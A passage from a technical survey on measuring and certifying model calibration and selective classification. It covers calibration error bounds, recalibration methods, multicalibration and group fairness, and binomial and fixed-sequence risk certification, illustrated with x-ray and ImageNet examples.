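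Because of its constants, the theorem does not constrain guarantees with the customary 95% confidence. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, so V_γ is too, and the right-hand side is negative once δ exceeds 0.046. At 99.5% confidence, with coin-flip outcomes, γ = 1/2, 10,000 examples and a target ECE of 0.005, the theorem requires the probability that S_γ is at most n² to be at least 56%. (If the outcome's variance is at least σ² at every input, V_γ is at least γσ², not σ² as Rossellini and colleagues remark.)

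A limit of n² values is also easy to meet. A 32-bit floating-point number between 0.5 and 1 can take only about 8.4 million values, which is fewer than n² for n = 3,000. An ordinary network can therefore meet the limit without its ECE becoming any easier to measure, because most values would still appear at most once in the test data.

An earlier result, from *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020), does apply at the 95% level. It covers recalibration methods that never map two different confidences to the same value, such as temperature scaling for two labels. If such a method guarantees, for every model and every distribution, that the gap between confidence and true accuracy on a new input is at most ε with probability 1 − α, then ε must be at least (0.5 − α)/2, however much data there is. For α = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.225.

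Guaranteeing that the true accuracy at each confidence is within ε of that confidence amounts to giving an interval of width 2ε that contains the true accuracy. If confidences never repeat, the data look the same whether the predictor is right 50% of the time at every confidence or always right at some confidences and always wrong at the others. The interval therefore also has to cover the outcomes 0 and 1, which makes it wide. Rossellini and colleagues show that their theorem leads to the same conclusion for very large samples and for any procedure, not only recalibration.

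### What smoothness adds

These impossibility proofs all allow the true accuracy to jump arbitrarily between neighbouring confidences. Suppose instead that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes by at most L times the change in confidence. Within a bin of width w, the gap can then vary by at most Lw, so averaging within bins can lower the ECE by at most Lw/2. For L = 1 and bins of width 0.05, a binned ECE computed from unlimited data is at most 0.025 too low.

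T-Cal, a test for miscalibration that Donghwan Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on a more general condition called Hölder smoothness. The curve may change by at most L·|p − p′|^s between confidences p and p′, for some positive s. A smaller s allows rougher curves, which need narrower bins. T-Cal uses a corrected estimate of the squared error like the one above, and the number of bins follows from the √B argument. With B bins, a gap of about B^(−s) can go unseen, and noise limits the smallest detectable squared gap to about √B/n. The two limits match when B is about n^(2/(4s+1)). For s = 1 and 10,000 inputs, that means about 40 bins and a smallest detectable gap of about 0.025, ignoring constants.

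The result depends on this assumption, and Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify it in practice. It is probably reasonable for a model whose confidence is a simple function of a few measurements. It is harder to defend for a large network, and there is no reason to believe it if someone has tampered with the confidences.

### The cutoff error and a single threshold

We can estimate the cutoff error without assuming smoothness. We sort the inputs from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of Z − p, starting from zero. If inputs share a confidence, we add them all before recording the total. The estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest totals, divided by n. For the ten invented predictions, the highest total is the starting value, 0, and the lowest is −1.40, after the seventh input, so the estimated cutoff error is 1.40/10 = 0.14.

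Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true cutoff error by at most

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.22, so an engineer cannot certify a cutoff error below 0.2 for any model with that much data, even if the estimated error is zero. Certifying an error of 0.01 would take more than five million examples.

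The number 20 comes from several cautious steps in the proof. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one, gives a tighter bound when applied once to the confidences of the correct predictions and once to all confidences. The error in any interval is then at most 4√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.06 in the same case. For intervals that run from a threshold up to 1, the bound halves to about 0.03 and holds for all thresholds at once.

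A designer who fixes one threshold before looking at the data can do better still. Selective accuracy depends on the average of (p − Z)·1{p ≥ t}, and each term in it lies between t − 1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent numbers in a fixed range, gives a one-sided margin of

(2 − t)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which is about 0.013 for t = 0.95. If the designer tries 20 thresholds and picks the best, δ has to be divided by 20, and the margin grows to 0.018.

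Each of these margins must still be divided by the coverage c. The next table shows the accuracy they guarantee at t = 0.95 with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, if the measured calibration error is zero and the coverage is known.

| Bound | Margin | c = 60% | c = 25% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossellini and colleagues, every interval | 0.224 | 57.6% | 5.2% | none |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, every interval | 0.059 | 85.1% | 71.3% | none |
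| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, every threshold | 0.030 | 90.1% | 83.2% | 35.8% |
| Hoeffding, one threshold fixed in advance | 0.013 | 92.9% | 89.9% | 69.3% |

Much of the loss at low coverage is avoidable. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation in every term, even though 95% of the terms are zero at 5% coverage. If we apply it only to the 500 answered inputs, the margin is 1.05 × √(ln 20/1000), or 5.7 points, with no division by c. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 69.3% to 89.3%.

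Simulation is a much more sensitive test of whether the model is perfectly calibrated than any of these bounds. We keep the confidences fixed, set each Z to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, compute the cutoff error, and repeat this many times. For 10,000 inputs with confidences near 0.8, the simulated errors average about 0.006 and exceed 0.01 about 5% of the time. A measured error of 0.03 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. An error of 0.005 wouldn't prove perfect calibration, because a slightly miscalibrated model could easily produce it.

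### Distance from calibration and access to the inputs

The distance from calibration, unlike the ECE and the cutoff error, depends on the inputs. Suppose there are only four possible x-rays, all equally common. Two get a confidence of 0.45 and two get 0.55, and at each level the model is right on one and wrong on the other. The smallest change that calibrates the model is to move all four to 0.5, so the distance is 0.05. Now suppose there are millions of x-rays with the same two confidences, and the model is again right on half of them at each level. Moving some of the correct ones from 0.45 to 0.5, and an equal number of wrong ones from 0.55 to 0.5, now calibrates the model. Only 9% of the x-rays have to move, so the distance is about 0.0045.

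The pairs (p, Z) have the same distribution in both cases, so we can't determine which distance is right even from an unlimited number of them. The accuracy above any threshold is also the same in both cases, so selective classification doesn't require knowing this.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the binned ECE to get an upper bound on the distance from calibration. Another option is to estimate the largest distance consistent with the pairs of confidences and outcomes, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that estimating it to better than a quadratic factor takes at least on the order of √k samples, where k is the number of distinct confidences.

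Observing the inputs makes the calibration distance identifiable, but estimating it can still take a very large sample. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that with N possible inputs, on the order of N/ε² samples are enough to estimate the distance to within ε, and at least on the order of √N/ε are necessary.

The lower bound comes from two populations that are hard to tell apart. In both, half of the data is spread over many inputs with confidence 1/2, and the other half over two inputs with confidences 1/3 and 2/3, on which the model is right half the time. In the first population, the model's success on each of the many inputs is a new coin flip each time the input appears. In the second, the model is always right or always wrong on each of them. Moving some of the wrong ones to 1/3 and some of the right ones to 2/3 then calibrates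 the model with half as much total change in confidence, so the distance to calibration is about 1/24 instead of 1/12. A sample can distinguish the populations only if one of the many inputs appears twice, which is unlikely before about √N draws, where N is the number of possible inputs, or about a million draws for a trillion possible x-rays.

An estimate that is rarely too high needs far fewer samples. On the order of 1/ε³ are enough to keep the distance computed on the sample from exceeding the true distance by more than ε, whatever N is. A large distance in the sample is therefore evidence of real miscalibration, but a small one is only weak evidence of good calibration, which is what someone certifying a model needs to show.

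Even with a complete description of the data, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor can be hard to compute. A perfectly calibrated predictor divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its true accuracy, so finding the nearest one means searching over all possible groupings. Qiao gives an algorithm that takes on the order of N⁴ steps if all inputs are equally common and each has a fixed outcome. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof for inputs of unequal frequency uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. The proof turns these numbers into input frequencies, so that a perfectly calibrated predictor is close enough only if some of them add up to exactly the right total. The distance can be approximated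 within ε in about (N/ε)^(O(1/ε)) steps, which grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

The lower distance from calibration avoids these difficulties by allowing a repair to split a single input among several confidences. It is within a factor of 2 of the smooth calibration error, which can be estimated to within ε from on the order of 1/ε² pairs. *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* (Wang and Yang, 2026) bounds the effect of this splitting for T equally weighted observations with fixed outcomes. Per observation, the true distance exceeds the lower distance by at most 41/T^(2/3), and by at most m/T if the model uses m distinct confidences. With 10,000 observations, the first bound is 0.088, and with 100 distinct confidences the second is 0.01. Apart from the constant, the first bound can't be improved for general inputs.

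Their result also applies to a whole population of very many equally common inputs, each always classified correctly or always incorrectly. The true and lower distances are then almost equal, and a moderate number of pairs is enough to estimate both to within a factor of about 2. The hard cases are populations where a few inputs make up much of the data, or where the same input can have different outcomes, as when radiologists disagree about the diagnosis for an x-ray.

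## How much data does recalibration need, and what does it guarantee?

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling correct a model's confidences by fitting a curve with one or two parameters. This takes little labelled data, but it can leave the model miscalibrated no matter how much data is used. Histogram binning and isotonic regression have guarantees that hold for every distribution, but they need more data. A hospital that wants 99% accuracy or reliable confidences within small groups of patients may need far more than it has.

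### Fitting a curve

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with a single input, the old score s. It replaces s with

h(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

and chooses a and b to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible. Platt's version also pulls the labels slightly away from 0 and 1. With 98 correct predictions in the calibration set, for example, the target for a correct prediction is 0.99 instead of 1. Temperature scaling usually fits its one parameter, T, by the same criterion.

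According to Kumar and colleagues, if some curve in the family has a calibration error of ε, reaching about that error takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however many different confidences the model outputs. But the family may contain no such curve, as Rossellini and colleagues show for Platt scaling with a score that takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally often. The accuracies in the next table are invented, and the last column shows the curve that Platt scaling approaches as the data grow.

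| Score | True accuracy | Output of Platt scaling | Output minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 26.6% | 0.366 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.75 | +0.05 |

With two parameters, the best fit only has to make the errors sum to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by its score. The errors in the table meet both conditions, yet the ECE is 0.075. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answers a quarter of the inputs and is right on only 70% of them.

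As a safeguard, Rossellini and colleagues propose measuring the cutoff error on the calibration set after Platt scaling and replacing the whole curve with a constant if the error exceeds a tolerance. They suggest a tolerance of about 22.4/√n, so the check would probably miss the example's cutoff error of 0.0375 with fewer than about 360,000 labelled inputs. The constant is also a poor fallback for a selective classifier, which would then answer everything or nothing.

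### Histogram binning

Histogram binning sorts the calibration inputs by confidence and divides them into B bins with the same number of inputs in each. Each new input gets the observed accuracy of the bin it falls into. Here are 11 invented inputs in three bins. In the version that Gupta and Ramdas analyse, the 4th and 8th confidences, 0.70 and 0.88, are the bin boundaries, and the bins' accuracies exclude those two inputs.

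| Bin | Calibration inputs inside | Z | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.63 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 to just under 0.88 | 0.74, 0.79, 0.83 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.88 and above | 0.93, 0.96, 0.99 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

A new x-ray with a confidence of 0.86 gets a recalibrated confidence of 0.67, and one with 0.91 gets 1.00. Three inputs are too few to justify a confidence of 1, because a model that is right 70% of the time gets three in a row right about a third of the time.

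With m inputs in a bin, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by up to 1/(2√m). Estimating it to within ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² inputs per bin, or B/ε² in total for B bins.

Gupta and Ramdas prove that we can use the same inputs to place the boundaries and to compute the averages. Earlier proofs relied on splitting the calibration set in two, with one part for each step. The split is unnecessary because, once we know the boundary confidences, the inputs that lie strictly between two of them behave like independent draws from that range. Without the split, only the B − 1 boundary inputs are left out of the averages, while splitting typically leaves out half of the data.

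### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two guarantees with a tolerance ε and a failure rate α. Both must hold for every distribution.

- Marginal calibration: for a new random input, the confidence is within ε of the true accuracy at that confidence, with probability at least 1 − α. The probability is over the calibration set and the new input together.
- Conditional calibration: with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set alone, the gap is at most ε at every confidence the model outputs.

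A marginally calibrated method can still be miscalibrated on the inputs a selective classifier answers. With ten equal bins and α = 0.1, a method could be exactly calibrated in nine bins, assign 0.99 confidence in the top bin even though every prediction there is wrong, and still be marginally calibrated. If a hospital released only the predictions in the top bin, all of them would be wrong.

Conditional calibration rules this out. It limits the gap at every confidence, so the earlier bound for a uniform gap applies:

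selective accuracy ≥ t − ε for every threshold t.

Since this covers all thresholds at once, the hospital can choose t after looking at the calibration data.

For histogram binning without a split, let m be n/B rounded down, minus one. Theorem 3 in Gupta and Ramdas's paper guarantees conditional calibration with

ε = √(ln(2B/α)/(2m)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each bin and divides the failure rate among the B bins. Theorem 4 gives a marginal guarantee with ln(2/α) in place of ln(2B/α), for a version of the method that adds tiny random numbers to keep the bins' outputs distinct. The next table compares how much data these results require for ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and ten bins.

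| Method | Guarantee | Calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample, earlier bound | Marginal | about 17,500 |
| No split, Theorem 4 | Marginal | 1,510 (1,500 in the paper) |
| No split, Theorem 3 | Conditional | 2,660 |
| No split, boundary inputs included in the averages | Conditional | 2,900 |

In practice, less data may be enough. On records of credit card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas reached the marginal target with 500 inputs when they didn't split the data, and with 1,000 when they did. They suggest 5 bins for 1,000 inputs, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which give conditional tolerances of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The ECE is smaller because it averages over bins instead of taking the worst one. Its expected value is at most about √(B/(2n)), or 0.03 for 10 bins and 5,000 inputs.

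### The sample size for a 99% target

A tolerance of 0.1 isn't much use to a hospital, since a threshold of 0.95 would guarantee only 85% accuracy. Suppose the hospital wants 99% accuracy, again with ten bins and a failure rate of 10%. With ε = 0.01, the threshold would have to be 1, so the top bin could contain no mistakes. With ε = 0.005, the threshold is 0.995, and Theorem 3 requires ln(200)/(2 × 0.005²), or about 106,000 inputs in the top bin. Each bin holds the same number of inputs, so the total is about 1.06 million.

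Most of this is again the price of Hoeffding's inequality, because a bin that is right 99.5% of the time varies much less than the inequality allows for. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that takes this into account. For a bin with N inputs and observed variance V, the gap is at most

√(2V·ln(3B/α)/N) + 3·ln(3B/α)/N.

With an observed accuracy of 99.5%, V is about 0.005, and 7,600 inputs in the top bin, or 76,000 in total, are enough. This bound assumes that the bins were fixed beforehand, so the hospital needs more data to set their boundaries.

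The bound also assumes a fixed sample size. A hospital that keeps labelling x-rays until the bound looks good enough will sometimes stop too early. Gupta and colleagues give another bound that stays valid however long labelling continues. They describe the difference as small, but in this example it raises the number of labelled x-rays required for the top bin from 7,600 to about 30,000.

### Isotonic regression

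Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the old confidence with the smallest squared error. One way to compute it is to sort the inputs by confidence, treat each as its own group, and merge neighbouring groups whenever the lower-confidence group has the higher accuracy. For the 11 inputs above, this gives 0 for the lowest confidence, 0.5 for the next two, 0.67 for the three from 0.70 to 0.79, and 1 for the remaining five. The engineer doesn't have to choose the number of bins.

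Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cutoff error afterwards is at most

(30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n.

For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs this is 0.35, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 12.5 million inputs. The proof is better than its constants. It uses the fact that isotonic regression leaves a measured cutoff error of exactly zero on its own calibration set, because each step of the function is an average of outcomes. Only sampling error remains. Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality at that point, as in the estimate of the cutoff error, reduces the bound from 0.35 to about 0.06. For the inputs above a threshold it is 0.03, so

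selective accuracy ≥ t − 0.03/c for every threshold.

At t = 0.95 and 25% coverage, that guarantees about 83%. The division by c matters because the top step can rest on very few inputs. If the most confident calibration input is correct, isotonic regression gives it a confidence of 1, even if every other input is doubtful.

### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their scaling-binning method splits the calibration set into three parts:

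1. Fit a curve g, such as Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Use the second part to choose B bins that contain equal numbers of g's outputs.
3. In each bin, output the average value of g over the third part.

The last step averages points on the curve, while histogram binning averages outcomes. The curve's values within a bin might range from 0.90 to 0.93, whereas each outcome is 0 or 1, so a few inputs are enough to average the curve's values precisely. The method needs on the order of B + 1/ε² samples instead of B/ε². For B = 100 and ε = 0.02, that is 2,600 instead of 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments with 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and one-fifth as large on ImageNet.

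The guarantee is relative to the best curve in the family. With enough data, and with high probability,

(calibration error)² ≤ 2 × (best curve's calibration error)² + ε²,

where the calibration error is the root of the average squared gap. The theorem also assumes that the family has finitely many parameters and that its curves are smooth and never map two scores to the same output. If the best curve has an error of 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.07. Gupta and Ramdas object that for some distributions every such curve is badly miscalibrated, and then the theorem guarantees nothing useful. On the four scores in the Platt example, scaling-binning could reproduce Platt scaling's errors. However, it has only B distinct outputs, so the engineer could at least measure those errors, which is impossible without further assumptions for a continuous curve.

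All these methods adjust a single number per input. Calibrating the probabilities of all k labels together is harder because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with k. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) gives a method that recalibrates a given model with only about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and barely increases its squared error. The method guarantees that, for every label and bin, the calibration error multiplied by the bin's share of the inputs is at most ε. If ε is 0.01, a bin with 1% of the inputs can therefore have a calibration error of any size. The required sample grows quickly for measures closer to the ECE, which adds up the errors of all bins, and the method does not cover the ECE itself.

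### Accuracy gaps between groups

As we saw, a calibrated model can be much less accurate on x-rays from an older scanner than on those from a newer one, and abstention can widen the gap. Suppose 80% of a hospital's x-rays come from a new scanner and 20% from an old one. Suppose also that the model gives half of each scanner's x-rays a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.76.

| Confidence | Accuracy, new scanner | Accuracy, old scanner | Accuracy, all |
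|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.76 | 75% | 80% | 76% |
| All inputs | 87.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% |

The confidences are perfectly calibrated over all x-rays. At a threshold of 0.9, overall accuracy rises from 85.5% to 95%. But the accuracy gap between the scanners widens from 10 points to 25, and accuracy on the old scanner's x-rays falls from 77.5% to 75%.

This also happens with real data. Casacuberta and Kanade's *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues (2021) that abstention can magnify disparities between groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), abstention may reduce accuracy for the groups where it is already lowest, because the model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. But Jones and colleagues also found that abstention improved accuracy in all groups when models were trained to be about equally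 accurate on every group without abstention.

No function of the confidence alone can help in the scanner example, because it has to treat both scanners' x-rays alike. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about models that flag toxic comments, where a uniform correction fixes uniform miscalibration but not errors specific to one subgroup. The paper compares the ECE within each subgroup with the ECE on the remaining data. In the scanner example, the ECE is 0.12 for the old scanner and 0.03 for the new one, although it is zero over all x-rays.

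A hospital that knows which scanner took each x-ray can recalibrate the two groups separately. The old scanner's confidences become 0.75 and 0.80, and the new scanner's become 1.00 and 0.75. A given confidence now means the same accuracy in both groups, a condition known as sufficiency. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves performance in every group when sufficiency holds. But at a threshold of 0.9, the model now classifies half of the new scanner's x-rays and none of the old one's. Only a better model for the old scanner can remove this remaining disparity in coverage.

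### Multicalibration and its cost

Separate recalibration becomes impractical when groups overlap. A patient may be over 70, female, diabetic and x-rayed on the old scanner, and few patients share the whole combination. Multicalibration requires the confidences to be calibrated within each listed group, but not within every combination of groups. Rabanser and Papernot define the multicalibration error for selective classification as

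max over w of |E[(Z − p)·w]|,

where each weight w lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the input, the confidence or the network's internal features. If one of the weights is 1 for answered x-rays from the old scanner and 0 for all others, then

selective accuracy on the old scanner ≥ t − multicalibration error / c_old,

where c_old is the fraction of all x-rays that come from the old scanner and get an answer. The weights have to depend on the confidence for this to work. Rabanser and Papernot write that indicators of demographic groups are enough for calibration within each group, but those ensure only that each group's mean confidence matches its accuracy. This weaker property is called multiaccuracy. For example, a model that reports 0.9 and 0.7 equally often for a group and is right 80% of the time at both levels is multiaccurate but not calibrated.

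The usual algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level with a large gap, shifts those confidences by the gap, and repeats. Each shift lowers the average squared error, so the process must end. In the scanner example, moving the old scanner's 0.95 to 0.75 affects 10% of all x-rays and lowers the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Casacuberta and Kanade put the number of searches on the order of 1/ε² for multiaccuracy and 1/ε⁶ for multicalibration.

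*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration with error ε takes about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For ε = 0.01, that is a million samples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants. The number of groups matters very little because the upper bound depends only on its logarithm.

The lower bound uses a problem with roughly 1/ε possible inputs, whose true probabilities increase in steps. The groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor must get nearly every step right. Estimating one step to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. A small, fixed list of groups needs fewer samples. Two groups divide the inputs into at most four cells, and predicting the average in each cell takes on the order of 4/ε² samples. Ten groups can produce 1,024 cells, and the general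 method then needs less data at ε = 0.01.

The comparison with ordinary calibration exaggerates the difference in sample requirements for selective classification. A constant prediction achieves the 1/ε² rate but is useless for deciding when to abstain. Histogram binning with 1/ε bins also takes about 1/ε³ samples.

Small groups are a bigger problem. The paper's error measure averages a group's errors over all inputs, so a group with 2% of the patients can contribute at most 0.02 to it. Keeping the ECE within that group below 0.05 requires ε = 0.001, and the general rate then gives about a billion samples. The best known method also outputs randomized predictions, so two identical x-rays could get different confidences.

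### One predictor for many abstention costs

Besides its use in fairness, multicalibration can be used to build an omnipredictor, a single predictor that users with different losses can each adapt with a simple formula, without retraining. Casacuberta and Kanade extended this idea to abstention in a NeurIPS 2025 paper.

The user takes the predicted probability of "yes", computes the expected cost of the best prediction and of abstaining, and picks the cheaper option. This is Chow's rule with more general costs. The model always abstains on a single interval of probabilities, which depends only on the costs:

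| Loss | Cost of abstaining | Abstain between |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Absolute error | 0.3 if the answer is "yes", 0.1 if "no" | 0.125 and 0.75 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.113 and 0.887 |

The second row might suit a hospital where a delay harms patients who have pneumonia. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for abstaining and p for predicting "no", and the two are equal at p = 0.125.

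If the predictor is multicalibrated with error ε, its loss is close to that of the best rule in a chosen class, even if that rule was trained for the user's particular loss function. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction, the difference is at most 5ε. Calibration alone makes the predictor's probabilities reliable but doesn't guarantee this, because a competing rule might use information in the input that the predictor ignores. Multicalibration limits how much rules in the class can gain from that information.

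Casacuberta and Kanade tested the method on 10,000 synthetic examples against small decision trees trained separately for each abstention penalty. With absolute error and a penalty of 0.1, the single predictor answered 22% of inputs with a total loss of 0.088. The tree answered 2.3% with a loss of 0.098, barely below the 0.1 from always abstaining. With a penalty of 0.2, the predictor answered 53% with a loss of 0.139, while the tree answered 3.8% with a loss of 0.194. Part of the advantage may come from the predictor being more flexible than a single small tree.

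The paper also proves a guarantee for a system that abstains whenever the predicted probability is between ε and 1 − ε. At most a fraction ε of all inputs get a wrong answer, and in every listed group the system abstains hardly more often than the best rule for that group. The guarantee requires only calibration and multiaccuracy, but with an error of at most ε²/8. For ε = 0.05, this limit is about 0.0003, and reaching it would take about ten million samples even at the rate for ordinary calibration.

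The rules used for comparison must also never give a wrong answer. If the x-rays are so ambiguous that every rule in the class that ever answers makes some mistakes, the only rule left for comparison is the one that always abstains, and the system may always abstain too. The guarantee is therefore most useful where some simple rule is almost never wrong on part of each group.

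## Can the accuracy of accepted answers be certified without calibration?

A designer can bound the true error rate on accepted inputs by counting the mistakes among the accepted inputs in a calibration set. The bound is distribution-free and holds however poorly the confidence scores match real frequencies. It requires much less data than certifying a small calibration error, but it covers only the thresholds that the designer tests.

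### One threshold fixed in advance

Suppose the designer fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration set. If n inputs in the set pass the threshold, let X be the number of these that the model gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that X has a binomial distribution for any given n, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is the selective risk. This requires only that the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same source as future inputs.

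The upper bound on the selective risk is the number b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{X} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n inputs. The left side is the probability of seeing X mistakes or fewer if the true risk is b. If the risk were higher than b, so few mistakes would occur less than a fraction δ of the time. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound.

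With no mistakes, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. A model that is wrong 5% of the time gets 59 inputs in a row right with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. So 59 accepted inputs without a mistake are enough to certify a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, but 58 are slightly too few. Certifying a risk below 1% takes 299 inputs without a mistake. The next table shows how many accepted inputs are needed if the model makes a few mistakes, or if the designer tests 20 thresholds and divides δ by 20 to allow for the search.

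| Mistakes | Risk below 5%, one threshold | Risk below 5%, 20 thresholds | Risk below 1%, one threshold | Risk below 1%, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 | 299 | 597 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 | 473 | 818 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 | 628 | 1,009 |
| 3 | 153 | 234 | 773 | 1,185 |

These are minimum numbers, and a designer should plan for more. A model with a true risk of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 accepted inputs in a row right. With 300 accepted inputs, it can make up to eight mistakes and still pass, and its chance of passing is about 85%. The table also counts only accepted inputs. At 5% coverage, the designer has to label about 1,180 inputs to find 59 that the model accepts.

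Counting mistakes on the accepted inputs gives a better accuracy guarantee than using the calibration error. In the earlier example, with 10,000 labelled inputs, 5% coverage and a threshold of 0.95, the best bound based on calibration error guaranteed 89.3% accuracy. If the model gets 25 of the same 500 accepted inputs wrong, the binomial bound guarantees about 93%.

### Searching for a threshold

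Designers usually want the lowest safe threshold, because it gives the highest coverage. But the more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that an unsafe one passes by luck. Suppose the score is useless and the model is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time at every threshold. The designer checks the top 59 inputs, then the top 93, 124 and 153, each time allowing the number of mistakes listed in the table's first column. Each check on its own passes less than 5% of the time, but at least one of the four passes almost 11% of the time.

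The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of K thresholds with δ/K in place of δ. All K bounds then hold together with confidence 1 − δ, so the designer can choose any of the thresholds. When the predictor makes no mistakes on accepted inputs, testing 20 thresholds only doubles the number of accepted inputs required.

Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the algorithm that *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* introduced in 2017, saves on the correction by testing few thresholds:

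1. Sort the m labelled inputs by their score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the list and compute the binomial bound, with δ divided by log₂ m (rounded up).
3. If the bound is below the target risk, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each step halves the part of the list that is left to search.
4. After log₂ m steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

For 25,000 images, that is 15 steps. By the paper's theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the bounds computed along the way hold. The last bound can still be above the target if the last threshold tried was too low, so a user has to check that bound or go back to the last threshold that passed.

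The proof has a gap. Each step of the search depends on the mistakes counted in the previous one, so the search could end up at any of thousands of thresholds, but the proof treats each threshold as chosen without looking at the labels. The correction is still sufficient if the designer fixes the list of candidates in advance and a higher threshold never has a higher true risk. In that case, once a safe threshold fails, the search moves only to stricter ones, which are also safe. A false certificate can then arise only on the single path where, until the error, every safe threshold passes and every unsafe one fails, and that path has at most 15 steps. If a higher threshold can have a higher risk, the cautious choice is to divide δ by the total number of candidates.

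The algorithm's best-known result concerns ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. Geifman and El-Yaniv counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. They reported a guaranteed error of 2%, with 99.9% confidence, at almost 60% coverage. On about 25,000 other images the error was 1.9%, so the threshold worked. (When only the single best guess counted, coverage at the same target was 26%.)

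However, their figures don't support a confidence of 99.9%. The network made about 269 mistakes on roughly 14,800 accepted calibration images. By the binomial formula, this certifies an error rate of at most 2% with only about 95% confidence, even before correcting for the search over thresholds. At 99.9% confidence, and after correcting for the 15 thresholds searched, the bound is about 2.3%. Certifying 2% at that confidence would have required a stricter threshold, and so somewhat lower coverage.

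### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses a threshold by testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its risk is above the target α. If the model makes X mistakes on n accepted inputs, the p-value is the probability that a model with a risk of exactly α would make X or fewer. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold's risk is no higher than α.

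Fixed-sequence testing, one of the procedures they describe, needs no correction for the number of thresholds. The designer sets the order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow. In the example of the useless score, the top 59 inputs would have to pass before the designer could test the top 93, so the chance of a false certificate would stay below 5%.

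The order must not depend on the calibration data. Any such order gives a valid guarantee, but a bad one can stop the procedure before it reaches a useful threshold. Going from strict to lenient works well if the risk falls as the threshold rises, which is usual but not certain. In the earlier hospital example, the model was right on only 55% of the x-rays with a confidence of 0.95, which made up 5% of the total. Suppose all the others have a confidence of 0.9 and the model is right on 90% of them. A threshold of 0.9 would give 88% accuracy on all x-rays and meet a target of 85%. But the procedure tests 0.95 first, and when that threshold fails, it stops without returning one.

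The sequence can also stop early because the strictest thresholds accept too few inputs. For a target of 5% and a confidence of 95%, any threshold that accepts fewer than 59 calibration inputs fails even if the model makes no mistakes. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 calibration images and a target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Another remedy is to start at several points in the sequence and divide δ among them. In the hospital example, a second start at 0.9 would have reached the safe threshold.

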